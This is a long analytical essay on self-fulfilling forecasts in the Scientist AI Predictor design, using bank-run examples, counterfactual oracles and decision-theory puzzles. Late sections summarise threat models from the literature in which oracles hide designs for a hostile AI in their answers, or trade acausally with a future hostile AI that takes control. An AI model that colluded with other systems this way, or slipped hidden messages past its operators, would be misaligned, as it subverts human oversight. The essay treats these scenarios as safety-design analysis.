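A computer also publishes numbers with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The Scientist AI Predictor returns numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, and no finite number of digits can represent 0.6 exactly in binary. With eight digits, the possible forecasts are multiples of 1/256. If the system rounds the bank's response to the nearest multiple, both 153/256 and 154/256 (about 0.598 and 0.602) are fixed points. They are so close that the choice between them is harmless here, but rounding can do more damage where the response is steep.

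Steepness also affects whether there is only one correct forecast. If *f* has two fixed points, it rises between them by exactly the distance between them, so its average slope there is 1. A response function whose slope always stays below some number less than 1 therefore can't have two. The bank with slope 0.5, for example, has only one correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use the general version of this fact, Banach's fixed-point theorem.

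### Two correct answers, a calm bank and a bank run

Now suppose that depositors react more strongly, because each of them also worries about what the others will do. The response function is

$$f(q) = 2q - 0.5,$$

except that the probability of failure never goes below 0.05 or above 0.95. There are three fixed points. If 0.05 goes out, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If 0.95 goes out, they rush to withdraw and it fails with probability 0.95. A forecast of 0.50 also comes true.

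A predictor can't use accuracy to choose between the calm bank and the bank run. At a fixed point, the forecast *q* equals the probability, so the expected Brier loss is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0475 for both the low forecast of 0.05 and the high forecast of 0.95. Their expected logarithmic losses are also equal, at about 0.199. Both losses are higher at 0.50, where the outcome is most uncertain.

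A track record can't distinguish between the two policies either. Across twenty such banks, a forecaster who publishes 0.95 for each should expect nineteen to fail, and one who publishes 0.05 should expect one to fail, so both are perfectly calibrated. King and Mertens point out more generally that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal, so neither people nor machines detect that anything needs correcting.

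Repeated correction makes the answer depend on the starting point. A forecast that starts at 0.49 moves through 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34 and 0.18 to 0.05. One that starts at 0.51 moves through 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82 to 0.95. The slope of 2 doubles the distance from 0.50 at each step, until the response reaches one of its limits. The choice of starting value may look like a technical detail, but it could decide whether the bank survives.

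A smoother curve can have the same pattern. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated correction moves any starting prediction below 0.6 to 0.1 and any above 0.6 to 0.9. The expected Brier loss is again the same at the two outer points, this time 0.09.

Palacio-Vera helps explain which situations have several correct forecasts. In his model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like a driver who avoids a road she expects to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in his example of a bank run. With enough hermits, the outcome is stable, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about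 the bank, because her announcement coordinates the depositors, who then make it true.

### No correct answer

Suppose instead that a regulator rescues only banks with a published forecast of 0.5 or more. A bank fails with probability 0.1 if it is rescued and 0.9 if it isn't. So *f*(*q*) is 0.9 for *q* below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise.

No forecast is correct once published. If the forecaster publishes 0.9, the regulator steps in and the probability drops to 0.1. If she publishes 0.1, nobody helps and it rises to 0.9. The curve showing the resulting probability for each forecast jumps over the diagonal at 0.5 without touching it, so the probability never equals the forecast.

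The smallest possible mismatch is 0.4, which occurs when she publishes 0.5 and the bank fails with probability 0.1. Publishing 0.49 raises the mismatch only to 0.41, but it raises the probability of failure to 0.9. If the regulator instead acted only on forecasts *above* 0.5, publishing 0.5 would still give the smallest mismatch, 0.4, but the bank would fail with probability 0.9. A rule that minimises the mismatch would publish 0.5 in both cases, regardless of what happens to the bank.

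If the reaction is continuous, a correct forecast exists again, but a small error can make the forecast useless. If the probability of a rescue rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.49 to 0.51, then 0.50 is a fixed point, because publishing it makes the failure probability 0.50. But publishing 0.495, half a percentage point lower, would make the failure probability 0.70.

Staying silent doesn't solve the problem in this case. A regulator who acts only on published forecasts won't rescue a bank with no forecast, so the probability of failure remains 0.9. A vague answer such as "between 0.1 and 0.9" might well be correct, but depositors would learn very little from it.

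### The rules in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues address all of this with a consistency condition, their Definition 3.41. Before releasing an answer *q* to the question of how likely *y* is given *x*, the scaffold should look for a value that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, do(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the Predictor's forecast for *y* supposing that *q* is issued, which in the bank example is *f*(*q*). The answers that satisfy the condition are therefore fixed points, and there may be several or none. If there are several, the scaffold applies its audited criteria to choose among them, and if there are none, it can choose an answer that approximately minimises the mismatch between the two sides.

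Most of the criteria they list as acceptable don't decide between the calm bank and the bank run. Both answers have zero mismatch. Calibration on the fixed data and scores on a fixed test set measure the Predictor, and since the same Predictor endorses both answers, these measures can't distinguish them. The remaining criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of the harmful event *H*. If *H* includes bank failures, the scaffold releases 0.05. If the designers wrote *H* with only deadly toxins in mind, the two forecasts may look equally harmless, and the scaffold would then need another rule.

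The rule for cases without a fixed point is weaker. As the regulator example shows, answers with nearly the same mismatch can have opposite effects, and the word "approximately" lets the scaffold pick either 0.49 or 0.5. A careful designer would compare the predicted harm of silence with that of every answer whose mismatch is nearly minimal.

The guardrail can also block a correct answer. The original bank has a single fixed point at 0.60. Let *H* be the event that the bank fails. Releasing 0.60 raises the probability of *H* from 0.3 to 0.6, an increase of 1.25 in log-odds. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold withholds the forecast, so depositors see no number and the bank fails with probability 0.3. This may be the best result available, but it means the public can't get a correct forecast for this bank from this system.

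The 2026 paper is also inconsistent about which number the guardrail checks. In Definition 5.9, which measures the added harm, *q* is a value that the scaffold has chosen as an exact or approximate solution to the consistency condition. In Definition 5.11, which defines the guardrailed Predictor, *q* is *Q*(*y* | *x*), the Predictor's plain report. For the original bank, the first value is 0.60, and the second is 0.55 if expectations about release are uniform.

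The two definitions agree if the answer doesn't affect the event, as in most queries, or if the Predictor is certain that the scaffold will release the chosen fixed point. But a Predictor that knows about the guardrail shouldn't be certain of that. Suppose it expects the scaffold to release 0.60 with probability 0.8 and to withhold it otherwise. Its plain report is then 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54, but if 0.54 is released, the probability of failure is 0.57.

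The obvious fix is to use the scaffold's solution in both definitions, which fits the paper's other remarks about release. A system that follows Definition 5.11 literally would publish forecasts that, by its own Predictor's estimates, would be wrong once public. An assessor can test for this by checking whether a released probability matches the Predictor's probability for the event given that release.

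### How far a correct answer can be from the undisturbed outcome

Even when there is exactly one correct public forecast, it can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a bank has room for at most \$200 million in deposits and would end the year with \$100 million if nobody made a forecast. When someone publishes a forecast of the year-end total, depositors move money until the total is \$1 million below the forecast, or zero if it can't go lower.

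A forecast of \$100 million leads to deposits of \$99 million, and a forecast of \$99 million leads to deposits of \$98 million. The only correct forecast is zero, and publishing it empties the bank. If deposits instead ended up \$1 million above the forecast, the only correct forecast would be \$200 million. A gap of one dollar would give the same two results. The \$100 million that the bank would have kept without a forecast doesn't affect either result.

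Real depositors don't behave like this, but milder reactions can also move the answer a long way. If *f*(*q*) = *a* + *bq*, the fixed point is *a*/(1 − *b*), as long as this is not above 1. The slope *b* = 0.5 doubled the bank's probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.6. With *f*(*q*) = 0.1 + 0.88*q*, the bank would fail with probability 0.1 if the forecast stayed private, but the only correct public forecast is 0.83. Requiring forecasts to be correct after publication doesn't prevent this, since that requirement rules out 0.1 and allows 0.83.

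How worrying this is depends on how strongly real events respond to forecasts. Many hardly respond at all. A rain forecast, for example, doesn't change the rain. Bank runs and close elections can respond more, though often because they could already have gone either way. King and Mertens describe a 1968 experiment in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils would soon make remarkable intellectual gains. The researchers had picked these pupils, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained significantly more IQ points than the others. King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

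Forecasts can have much larger effects when they suggest something new to do. The owner of a shipping firm with a steady profit of \$1 million might ask a predictor for next year's figure. If the answer is zero, she may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the firm. If the answer is \$20 million, she may look for the one risky project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Her response could make either forecast correct. A program that searches for a figure that will still be correct after she sees it could find both answers without preferring either outcome, and the more figures it searches, the more of these strange answers it can find.

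A Predictor that only returns probabilities for single statements has less room for this. If the scaffold publishes two decimal places, there are only 99 forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. An assessor can ask the Predictor for *f*(*q*) at each one, plot the results, and see whether the curve meets the diagonal once, several times or never. The plot would have exposed the bank-run case and the steep response in the regulator case.

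The check gets harder when forecasts affect each other. Suppose that each of two banks fails with probability 0.1 plus 0.8 times the published forecast for the other bank. If the scaffold calculates bank A's forecast with bank B's set at 0.1, it gets 0.18. Publishing 0.18 for A raises the correct forecast for B to 0.244, and publishing 0.244 for B makes the forecast for A wrong. The forecasts are consistent only if both are 0.5, so the scaffold has to solve for them together. With twenty linked banks and forecasts to two decimal places, there are about 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, too many for any assessor to plot.

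Even for one bank, the plot is accurate only if the Predictor's 99 estimates are, and at most one of those estimates can be about the forecast that depositors actually see.

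## Asking what would happen under an answer that may never be given

The Predictor's estimates of a response function depend on how the scaffold poses the question.

Suppose half of all banks are weak and half sound. A weak bank fails within a year with probability 0.6, and a sound one with probability 0.1. A predictor's operators publish warnings about some banks, and a warning adds 0.1 to a bank's probability of failure because depositors withdraw money. The operators have the bank examiners' files, so they warn about 90% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones. Someone without the files asks about a bank picked at random.

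| Question | Chance that the bank is weak | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is failure, given that the operators issued a warning? | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65 |
| How likely is failure if the operators impose a warning, whatever the bank's condition? | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 |
| How likely is failure if they issue no warning, whatever the bank's condition? | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 |

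A depositor who has just read a warning needs 0.65, which reflects both the bad news about the bank and the damage the warning does. An operator deciding whether to publish needs to compare 0.45 with 0.35. A regulator who wants to know how banks would do if left alone needs 0.35.

The absence of a warning can also be evidence about a bank. If the operators could have warned about it and didn't, the chance that it is weak is only 0.1, and it fails with probability 0.15. Comparing 0.65 with 0.15 would put the warning's effect at 0.50, five times its real size. On the log-odds scale that is a rise of 2.35, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the warning. The correct comparison gives a rise of 0.42 on that scale, and the guardrail would let the warning through.

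### Treating one's own output as evidence

Conditioning works well for a system that only observes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how it fails once the system produces some of the events itself. In the paper's toy problem, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but it never sees where the prize was. When it observes the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

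Now the model has to choose a box itself. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, because that is how often the expert opens each one, and it draws box 1 at random. It then conditions on box 1 being open, as it did when it watched the expert. In the records, an open box always held the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had drawn box 2. The correct probability of a prize is 0.5, and Ortega and colleagues call the mistake "self-delusion".

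Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. The model picked the box without knowing where the prize was, so its choice carries no information about that:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

Another experiment used a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitated the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. In two of the three runs with conditioning, it settled mainly on a wrong arm. In all three runs with intervention, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

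The model got stuck because it treated its own pulls as evidence about which arm was best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a model that conditions on its own pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds are divided by 3, so a losing pull still doubles them. If the model treats its pull as an intervention instead, it updates only on the payout, and a losing pull divides the odds by 3.

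A stateless predictor's earlier answers aren't part of its input unless the scaffold includes them in a query, but the consistency check for public forecasts does put a candidate answer in the query. If the predictor conditioned on that answer being released, the check would be almost worthless. Suppose the system has been well calibrated, so that 20% of the banks fail when it releases 0.2 and 80% fail when it releases 0.8. Conditioning on a release of 0.2 then gives a failure probability of 0.2, and conditioning on a release of 0.8 gives 0.8. Every number would pass the check, because its release would be a sign that the evidence supported it.

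Conditioning does no harm if the query already includes everything the release depended on. If the asker has the examiners' file and knows that the bank is weak, then under either reading the probability of failure is 0.7 with a warning and 0.6 without one.

### Intervening on the released answer

The Scientist AI design uses the same remedy. Requirement 3.28 of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues says that training must teach the Predictor to answer queries of the form

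$$Q\big(y \mid x, do(\widetilde{Q}(a \mid b) = q)\big).$$

A scaffold could ask for the probability of *y* given *x* if the system releases *q* as its answer to how likely *a* is given *b*. The two questions can differ. For example, the scaffold could ask how likely one bank is to fail if the system releases 0.8 as the probability that a rival bank will fail.

When a calculation simulates the effects of a released answer, the requirement also forbids any signal from flowing back through that answer into the Predictor. Training may correct the Predictor's forecast of how depositors react to an answer of 0.8, but it may not adjust the answer to make them react differently.

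Under Remark 3.29, an intervention do() may change the probabilities of "future" variables but must not change those of "past" ones, which include the causal models, the records in the dataset, and anything that could have caused those records. An assessor can test this with the warning example, where the probability that the bank is weak should stay at 0.5 after an imposed warning. If it rises towards 0.9, the Predictor is treating the intervention as ordinary evidence.

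That test should cover more than the paper's past variables, because the paper's past ends with the dataset, before the answer is released. Suppose a large borrower defaults after the last record but before the release. The default can't have caused any record, so it counts as a future variable, and Remark 3.29 doesn't rule out a change in its probability. A separate rule that causes must come before their effects should prevent such a change, but an assessor who checked only the "past" variables wouldn't notice if the rule failed.

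According to Remark 3.30, interventional queries "are not part of our model as defined", because an expression with do() isn't a statement in the paper's language. The posterior used as the training target is defined only for queries in that language. The consistency check and the guardrail both use do() queries, so the paper has not yet given an exact target for the numbers they depend on.

The remark suggests closing the gap with response variables, which record how an outcome would respond to each possible setting. Assume that a warning never saves a bank. Then 35% of banks fail either way, 10% fail only if the operators warn about them, and 55% survive either way. The probability of failure under an imposed warning is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, which is an ordinary probability about kinds of bank. But nobody can observe the same bank both with and without a warning, so rewriting the question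 this way gives the Predictor no new data.

Under Remark 3.31, the consequences of released answers stay out of the current training run. If a bank fails after a warning, the designers may record the failure as an ordinary observation in a larger dataset for a later run. In that dataset, 65% of banks with warnings will have failed, and the next Predictor will have to work out how much of that failure rate the warnings caused.

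### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A different approach is to ensure that nobody reads some of the answers, and to have the predictor learn only from those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this design, the "counterfactual oracle", in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

1. The operators ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
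3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The probability of this "erasure event", *E*, is small.
4. If *E* happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule *S*.
5. If *E* doesn't happen, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is therefore

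$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers earn anything, so the best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so *o* cannot influence *F*, and the oracle has no use for a self-fulfilling prophecy. For the random bank it would answer 0.35, and for a bank that it knows to be weak, 0.6.

This oracle isn't a pure predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximises reward and would escape from its operators to get more of it. They designed the setup to make honesty the most rewarding option.

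The same idea can be described more plainly in terms of machine learning. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* separates training episodes, in which nobody reads the answer, from use episodes, in which people read it and the system does not learn. Wei Dai (2019) states this equivalence in the title *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a related scheme in which people label a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has answered. The training cases then resemble the cases people bring to the system, even if those change over time.

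The main drawback is that the answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. When people did read it, a company earned 70% of that undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The correct public forecast was 10.5, because the company would then have earned 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the erased answers but not on the ones that people read. Even if it learned perfectly, each published forecast would be too low by 30% of the undisturbed profit.

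For some purposes, people want a prediction of what would happen if no one read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we hope its predictions will turn out false because we acted on them. For example, a regulator can use a prediction that a bank will fail with probability 0.6 if left alone, even if her intervention then saves the bank.

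Erasure also yields few marked answers, only one for every hundred questions if the operators erase one answer in a hundred. A machine must be able to mark the answer, so the question "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The operators also mustn't put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

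The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* largely avoids this drawback. It erases answers only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. However, the operators then have no real unread answers to check that model against.

### Other oracles and later systems

An unread answer shows what happens without a forecast only if no other forecast replaces it. Suppose a second oracle covers the same banks and leads to warnings at the usual rates. When the operators erase the first oracle's answers, depositors still see those warnings, and 40% of banks fail instead of 35%. The first oracle learns to answer 0.40. The operators can fix this by using one random draw to erase both answers together, but rival firms with separate oracles would have to coordinate to do this.

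Armstrong later described a more dramatic failure in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two counterfactual oracles could each hide the design for a hostile AI in the last digits of an answer, and that AI would give the other oracle the maximum reward. When one answer is erased, people will probably still read the other, so each oracle gains if both hide such a design. Armstrong added that whether this happens depends on how the oracles make decisions and on the precautions around them.

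He also worried about messages from systems that don't exist yet. Suppose an oracle forecasts something two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take control tomorrow. That AI could make the forecast come true in return for an answer today that leads people to build it sooner. An oracle that ran a day earlier could make the same bargain with the AI that was built sooner, and oracles with overlapping forecasts could extend the chain of bargains further back in time.

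The chain has two weak points. It can make a hostile AI arrive sooner, but it can't create one that would otherwise never have existed. The AI must also reward the oracle when nobody has read the answer, although it benefits only when people have. An AI that cared only about its actual situation would not do this. Operators can break the chain by limiting forecasts to short periods, or by erasing together all the oracle answers published within the period of a forecast.

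These bargains require oracles that seek reward, so they don't directly threaten a predictor without goals. But a commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* described a version that requires no goals. One oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world where the other's answer is given but its own is not. Both forecasts happen to encode the same hostile program, which takes control and arranges prices and harvests to match the forecasts, so each oracle has correctly predicted the world it simulated.

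This is logically possible, but nothing in the example makes it likely. A forecast to two decimal places is also too short to contain a program. The risk would come from long answers and from searching through many of them for a consistent pair.

To fix this, the commenter proposed that each oracle suppose its own algorithm outputs "Null" wherever anyone runs or simulates it. This would remove the loop between the two oracles. But a supposition about what a computation returns is harder to make sense of than a supposition that a message was erased.

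### When another output is impossible

If a deterministic predictor returns 0.7 for a bank, then "if I answered 0.2" is a logical counterfactual, because the program can't return anything else. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong with such counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

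An agent that searches for long enough takes the five. The argument uses Löb's theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then they also prove the statement. Here the statement is "if I take the five I get \$5, and if I take the ten I get \$0".

- Suppose a proof of the statement exists. The agent will find it and take the five.
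- The agent then gets \$5, so the first half of the statement is true.
- The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
- A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to show this. By Löb's theorem, a proof exists.

The agent finds the proof that the ten is worthless, so it takes the five. That conclusion is "true" only because the agent takes the five.

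The same thing can happen to a predictor that aims only at accuracy. Suppose it must forecast the probability of a bank run, and either 0.05 or 0.95 would come true if released. The program searches for a proof that "if I release 0.95 it will be correct, and if I release 0.05 it will be wrong". It releases 0.95 if it finds one and 0.05 otherwise. If a proof exists, the program releases 0.95, depositors panic, and the forecast is correct. The claim about 0.05 is also true, because the program doesn't release 0.05. By the same use of Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the program causes a bank run because it has "proved" that 0.05 would have been wrong.

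Anyone who checked the forecast against the outcome would find no mistake. If the programmer had swapped the two numbers in the code, the program would have released 0.05 and the bank would probably have survived. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the same feature of their example, the choice of which action follows a proof and which is the default, breaks the symmetry.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a remedy for agents, which is to be willing to defy a proof about their own action. If an agent would take the ten on finding a proof that it takes the five, finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so the agent will never find one if its axioms are consistent. The remedy is less attractive for a predictor, because following the rule would mean releasing a number that the evidence doesn't support, and a bug in the proof search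 could trigger it.

The Scientist AI's Predictor could face a probabilistic version of the problem, even though the Scientist AI doesn't choose its answers by searching for proofs. If the Predictor can work out that its own code returns 0.7, it gives the output 0.2 a probability of zero, and the probability of failure given that output is zero divided by zero. Putting everything the release depends on into the query prevents self-delusion, but it also leads to this problem because it makes every output except one impossible.

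The design of Bengio and colleagues avoids the contradiction by using a separate variable, $\widetilde{Q}$, for the released answer. Supposing that $\widetilde{Q}$ is 0.2 is like supposing that someone typed 0.2 onto the screen. It doesn't require *Q* to return 0.2, or any calculation to have a different result. An intervention removes the rule that normally sets the released number, and the rest of the causal model determines what follows.

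Depositors don't know about the intervention, so they still treat 0.2 as good news about the bank. The prediction should include their reaction, because it is one of the effects of releasing the number.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training question more loosely. They want to ask the Predictor how likely an event would be "if you were to output *q*", while accepting that it may give a different answer. Taken literally, this question is about the Predictor's own output and has the five-and-ten difficulty. Interpreting it through the separate variable avoids that difficulty, but then the question covers only the effects of showing someone the number. It doesn't cover, for example, a copy of the Predictor in another office, which would still return 0.7.

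### Effects that leave no record

A well-defined question can still have a badly estimated answer. Suppose an analyst has a million records that show which banks the operators warned about and which banks failed, but doesn't have the examiners' files. The operators warned about half of the banks. Of those, 65% failed, compared with 15% of the rest.

These frequencies fit the original story, in which the operators mostly warned about weak banks and each warning added 0.1 to the probability of failure. They fit equally well if the operators chose banks at random and each warning added 0.5. An imposed warning leads to failure with probability 0.45 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. Another million records of the same kind would not show which case is true. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about a model trained only on recordings of an expert. They argue that even a dataset with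 every possible sequence would not be enough without assumptions about the hidden cause.

The records favour neither story, but a Bayesian predictor can still answer by relying on its prior. If it gives the two stories equal weight, it assigns a probability of 0.55 to failure under an imposed warning. This number accurately reflects the predictor's uncertainty, but it is not the correct probability under either story.

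The Scientist AI could also learn from documents about how the operators choose banks, or from how depositors reacted to credit-rating agencies. Under Requirement 3.32 of the 2026 paper, each future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past one, so what the Predictor learns from old reactions carries over to new ones. But the requirement doesn't determine which past reaction is the right model. People may trust a famous AI system more than a rating agency, or less, and there will be no record of which is true before the first release.

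Selective release can make some mistakes permanent. If the Predictor underestimates the harm from warnings, the scaffold publishes them, and the extra failures eventually appear in the data. But if the Predictor overestimates the harm, the scaffold withholds every warning, so no new record can correct the estimate. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same pattern in agents that mistakenly believe an action is bad. Such an agent doesn't take the action, so it never gets the feedback that might correct its belief.

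In LawZero's overview of the design, Fornasiere and colleagues write that ensuring accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals "remains an open problem". The guardrail depends on these evaluations for every candidate answer, so the problem affects the whole system's safety as well as its accuracy.

### Random releases and toy training cases

The standard way to separate an effect from its hidden causes is to randomise. If the operators tossed a coin to decide which banks to warn about, the failure rates would approach 0.45 in the warned group and 0.35 in the other. With about 190 banks in each group, the expected difference of 0.10 would be twice its standard error. But the 190 warnings would cause about 19 extra failures, and half of the banks in the warned group would be sound. The scaffold would also publish warnings that the Predictor's evidence doesn't support.

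Randomly withholding warnings is a better experiment, because nobody has to publish a false statement. The scaffold could first select the banks that warrant a warning, then withhold a random few of the warnings. Among the selected banks, 65% fail with a warning and 55% without one, which gives the same effect of 0.10. If the scaffold withheld one warning in twenty, it would need about 3,800 selected banks to get 190 cases without a warning. The depositors at those 190 banks would miss a warning that might have saved their money, and someone would have to decide whether the information justifies that risk.

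Randomisation can also change the reaction it is meant to measure. At present, a depositor who sees a warning can infer that the bank is weak with probability 0.9. If coin tosses decided whether to issue a warning in 10% of cases, that probability would fall to 0.86, which should make little difference. If coin tosses decided every case, it would be 0.5, and a depositor who knew this would have no reason to react. Experiments should therefore be a small part of normal use, which makes them slow.

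Toy training cases are safer and cheaper than real ones. Remark 3.29 suggests building small artificial situations in which a released forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. A designer could simulate thousands of banks whose depositors follow known rules, try every forecast on each one, and compare the Predictor's estimates with the true answers. Ortega and colleagues show how such exercises can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The model acts, an expert then reveals what the right action would have been, and training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to that action. In a toy world, the designer can act as the expert because they know the hidden facts.

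These exercises should teach the Predictor what do() means, for example that a warning doesn't make a bank's old accounts worse. They can't cover every case, because each intervention is a new kind of input. A history of three yes-or-no events has 8 possible forms, but 64 if each event could be an observation or an intervention. The Predictor would have to generalise from a small sample of these, and an assessor should test it on causal structures absent from its training.

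Tests on toy banks also can't show how strongly real depositors react. A Predictor could pass every artificial test and still estimate that a warning adds 0.3 when it adds 0.1. Randomly withholding warnings can correct that mistake, but only for warnings that the scaffold sometimes publishes. If the guardrail blocks an answer because the predicted result is a disaster, nobody should release that answer to test the prediction. The estimate then has to rest on similar past events and on the prior, and a good record on harmless answers is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

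## Checking for copies, simulations and questions about the predictor itself

A predictor can correctly estimate the effects of releasing each answer and still answer wrongly, because its output may be correlated with facts that the release doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, a person's choice is correlated with the contents of the box in this way. A predictor's output can similarly be correlated with another copy's answer, or with what somebody did after running a copy last week.

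Interventions in the Scientist AI design leave earlier events fixed. Causal decision theorists also treat earlier events as fixed when they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A pure predictor has no money at stake, so this rule should be judged by whether it makes the predictor's forecasts less accurate.

### Two instances forecast the same bank

Suppose two branches of a banking regulator each run an instance of the same Predictor and publish its answer. One branch asks how likely a certain bank is to fail within a year. The other asks about the same event in different words. Depositors read both numbers, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the bank fails with probability

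$$f = 0.3 + 0.25q_1 + 0.25q_2.$$

If both branches publish the same number, the only correct one is 0.60. But each branch's scaffold looks for a number that stays correct after its *own* release. One release has no effect on the other, so an intervention on $q_1$ leaves $q_2$ as uncertain as before. If the Predictor treats $q_2$ as independent with a mean of 0.5, the scaffold solves

$$q_1 = 0.3 + 0.25q_1 + 0.25 \times 0.5$$

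and gets 0.567. The other branch makes the same calculation and gets the same number. When both publish 0.567, the bank fails with probability 0.583.

Most of the error comes from the guess of 0.5. If an instance expects the other to publish *m*, its own best answer is 0.4 + *m*/3. If each expected the other to publish 0.60, both would answer 0.60. So a predictor that follows the causal rule can be perfectly accurate here if it forecasts the other instance well.

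Studying one release is more misleading when the reaction is stronger. Let the probability of failure be $0.9q_1 + 0.9q_2 - 0.4$, kept between 0.05 and 0.95. With the other answer at 0.5, the response to one release is $0.05 + 0.9q$, which has a single fixed point at 0.50. But if both instances give the same answer, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 are all fixed points. An assessor who plotted the effect of one release would see the curve cross the diagonal only at 0.50, miss the calm answer of 0.05, and conclude that the evidence settles the answer.

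The Scientist AI formalism has one variable for the released answer to each query, so the wording of a query matters. If a single system serves everybody, setting that variable changes the answer for everyone who types the same words. A paraphrased query has its own variable. A scaffold could set both variables to the same value before asking for a forecast, but something would first have to detect that the two queries mean the same thing and go to the same program. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interacting Predictors to future work.

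Neither instance has any stake in whether the bank fails. They lose accuracy because each treats a copy of itself as a stranger.

### A trader who has already run a copy

Last week a trader obtained a copy of the Predictor and gave it the statement "The trader sells her shares on 2 March". She had decided to sell on that day if the copy returned more than 0.5. Today an analyst, who knows her rule but not what the copy returned, gives the Predictor the same statement.

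Nothing released today can affect whether the trader sold last week. If the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that she sold, it gives 0.5 whichever answer the scaffold supposes. So 0.5 is the only answer that passes the consistency check, and the scaffold releases it. But the Predictor is stateless, so if its calculation is also deterministic, the copy returned 0.5 too. The trader sold only if the copy's answer was more than 0.5, so she didn't sell.

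A Predictor that returned either 1 or 0 would have been exactly right, because its copy would have returned the same number, and the trader would have sold after a 1 but not after a 0. The table also includes a second trader with the reverse rule, who sold if the copy returned 0.5 or less.

| Answer the program gives | Sells if above 0.5 | Brier loss | Sells if 0.5 or less | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
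| 0 | No sale | 0 | Sale | 1 |
| 0.5 | No sale | 0.25 | Sale | 0.25 |
| 1 | Sale | 0 | No sale | 1 |

For the first trader, the Predictor has a loss of 0.25 if it holds the past fixed, instead of a possible loss of 0. To do better, it would have to reason that if this program returns 1, the copy returned 1 as well. That reasoning serves only accuracy, and 0 and 1 are equally accurate. A program that answers 1 may contain a rule to take the higher of two correct answers, so its answer is no evidence that it favours the sale.

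With the reverse rule, no answer is right, because a sale happens exactly when the answer is 0.5 or lower. The lowest possible loss is 0.25, from answering 0.5, and confident answers have a much higher loss. Across a hundred such traders, the Predictor would answer 0.5 each time and all hundred would have sold. The regulator who rescued only banks with high published forecasts caused a similar problem, but there the scaffold could detect the mismatch by supposing that different forecasts were released. Here the check doesn't detect the problem, because the response curve is flat at 0.5.

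The guardrail has the same limitation. The sale has already happened and releasing an answer can't change it, so the added risk is zero for every candidate answer, even if the sale ruined a pension fund. That is correct for today's release, but the program that the builders trained influenced the sale, and no check at the time of release covers that.

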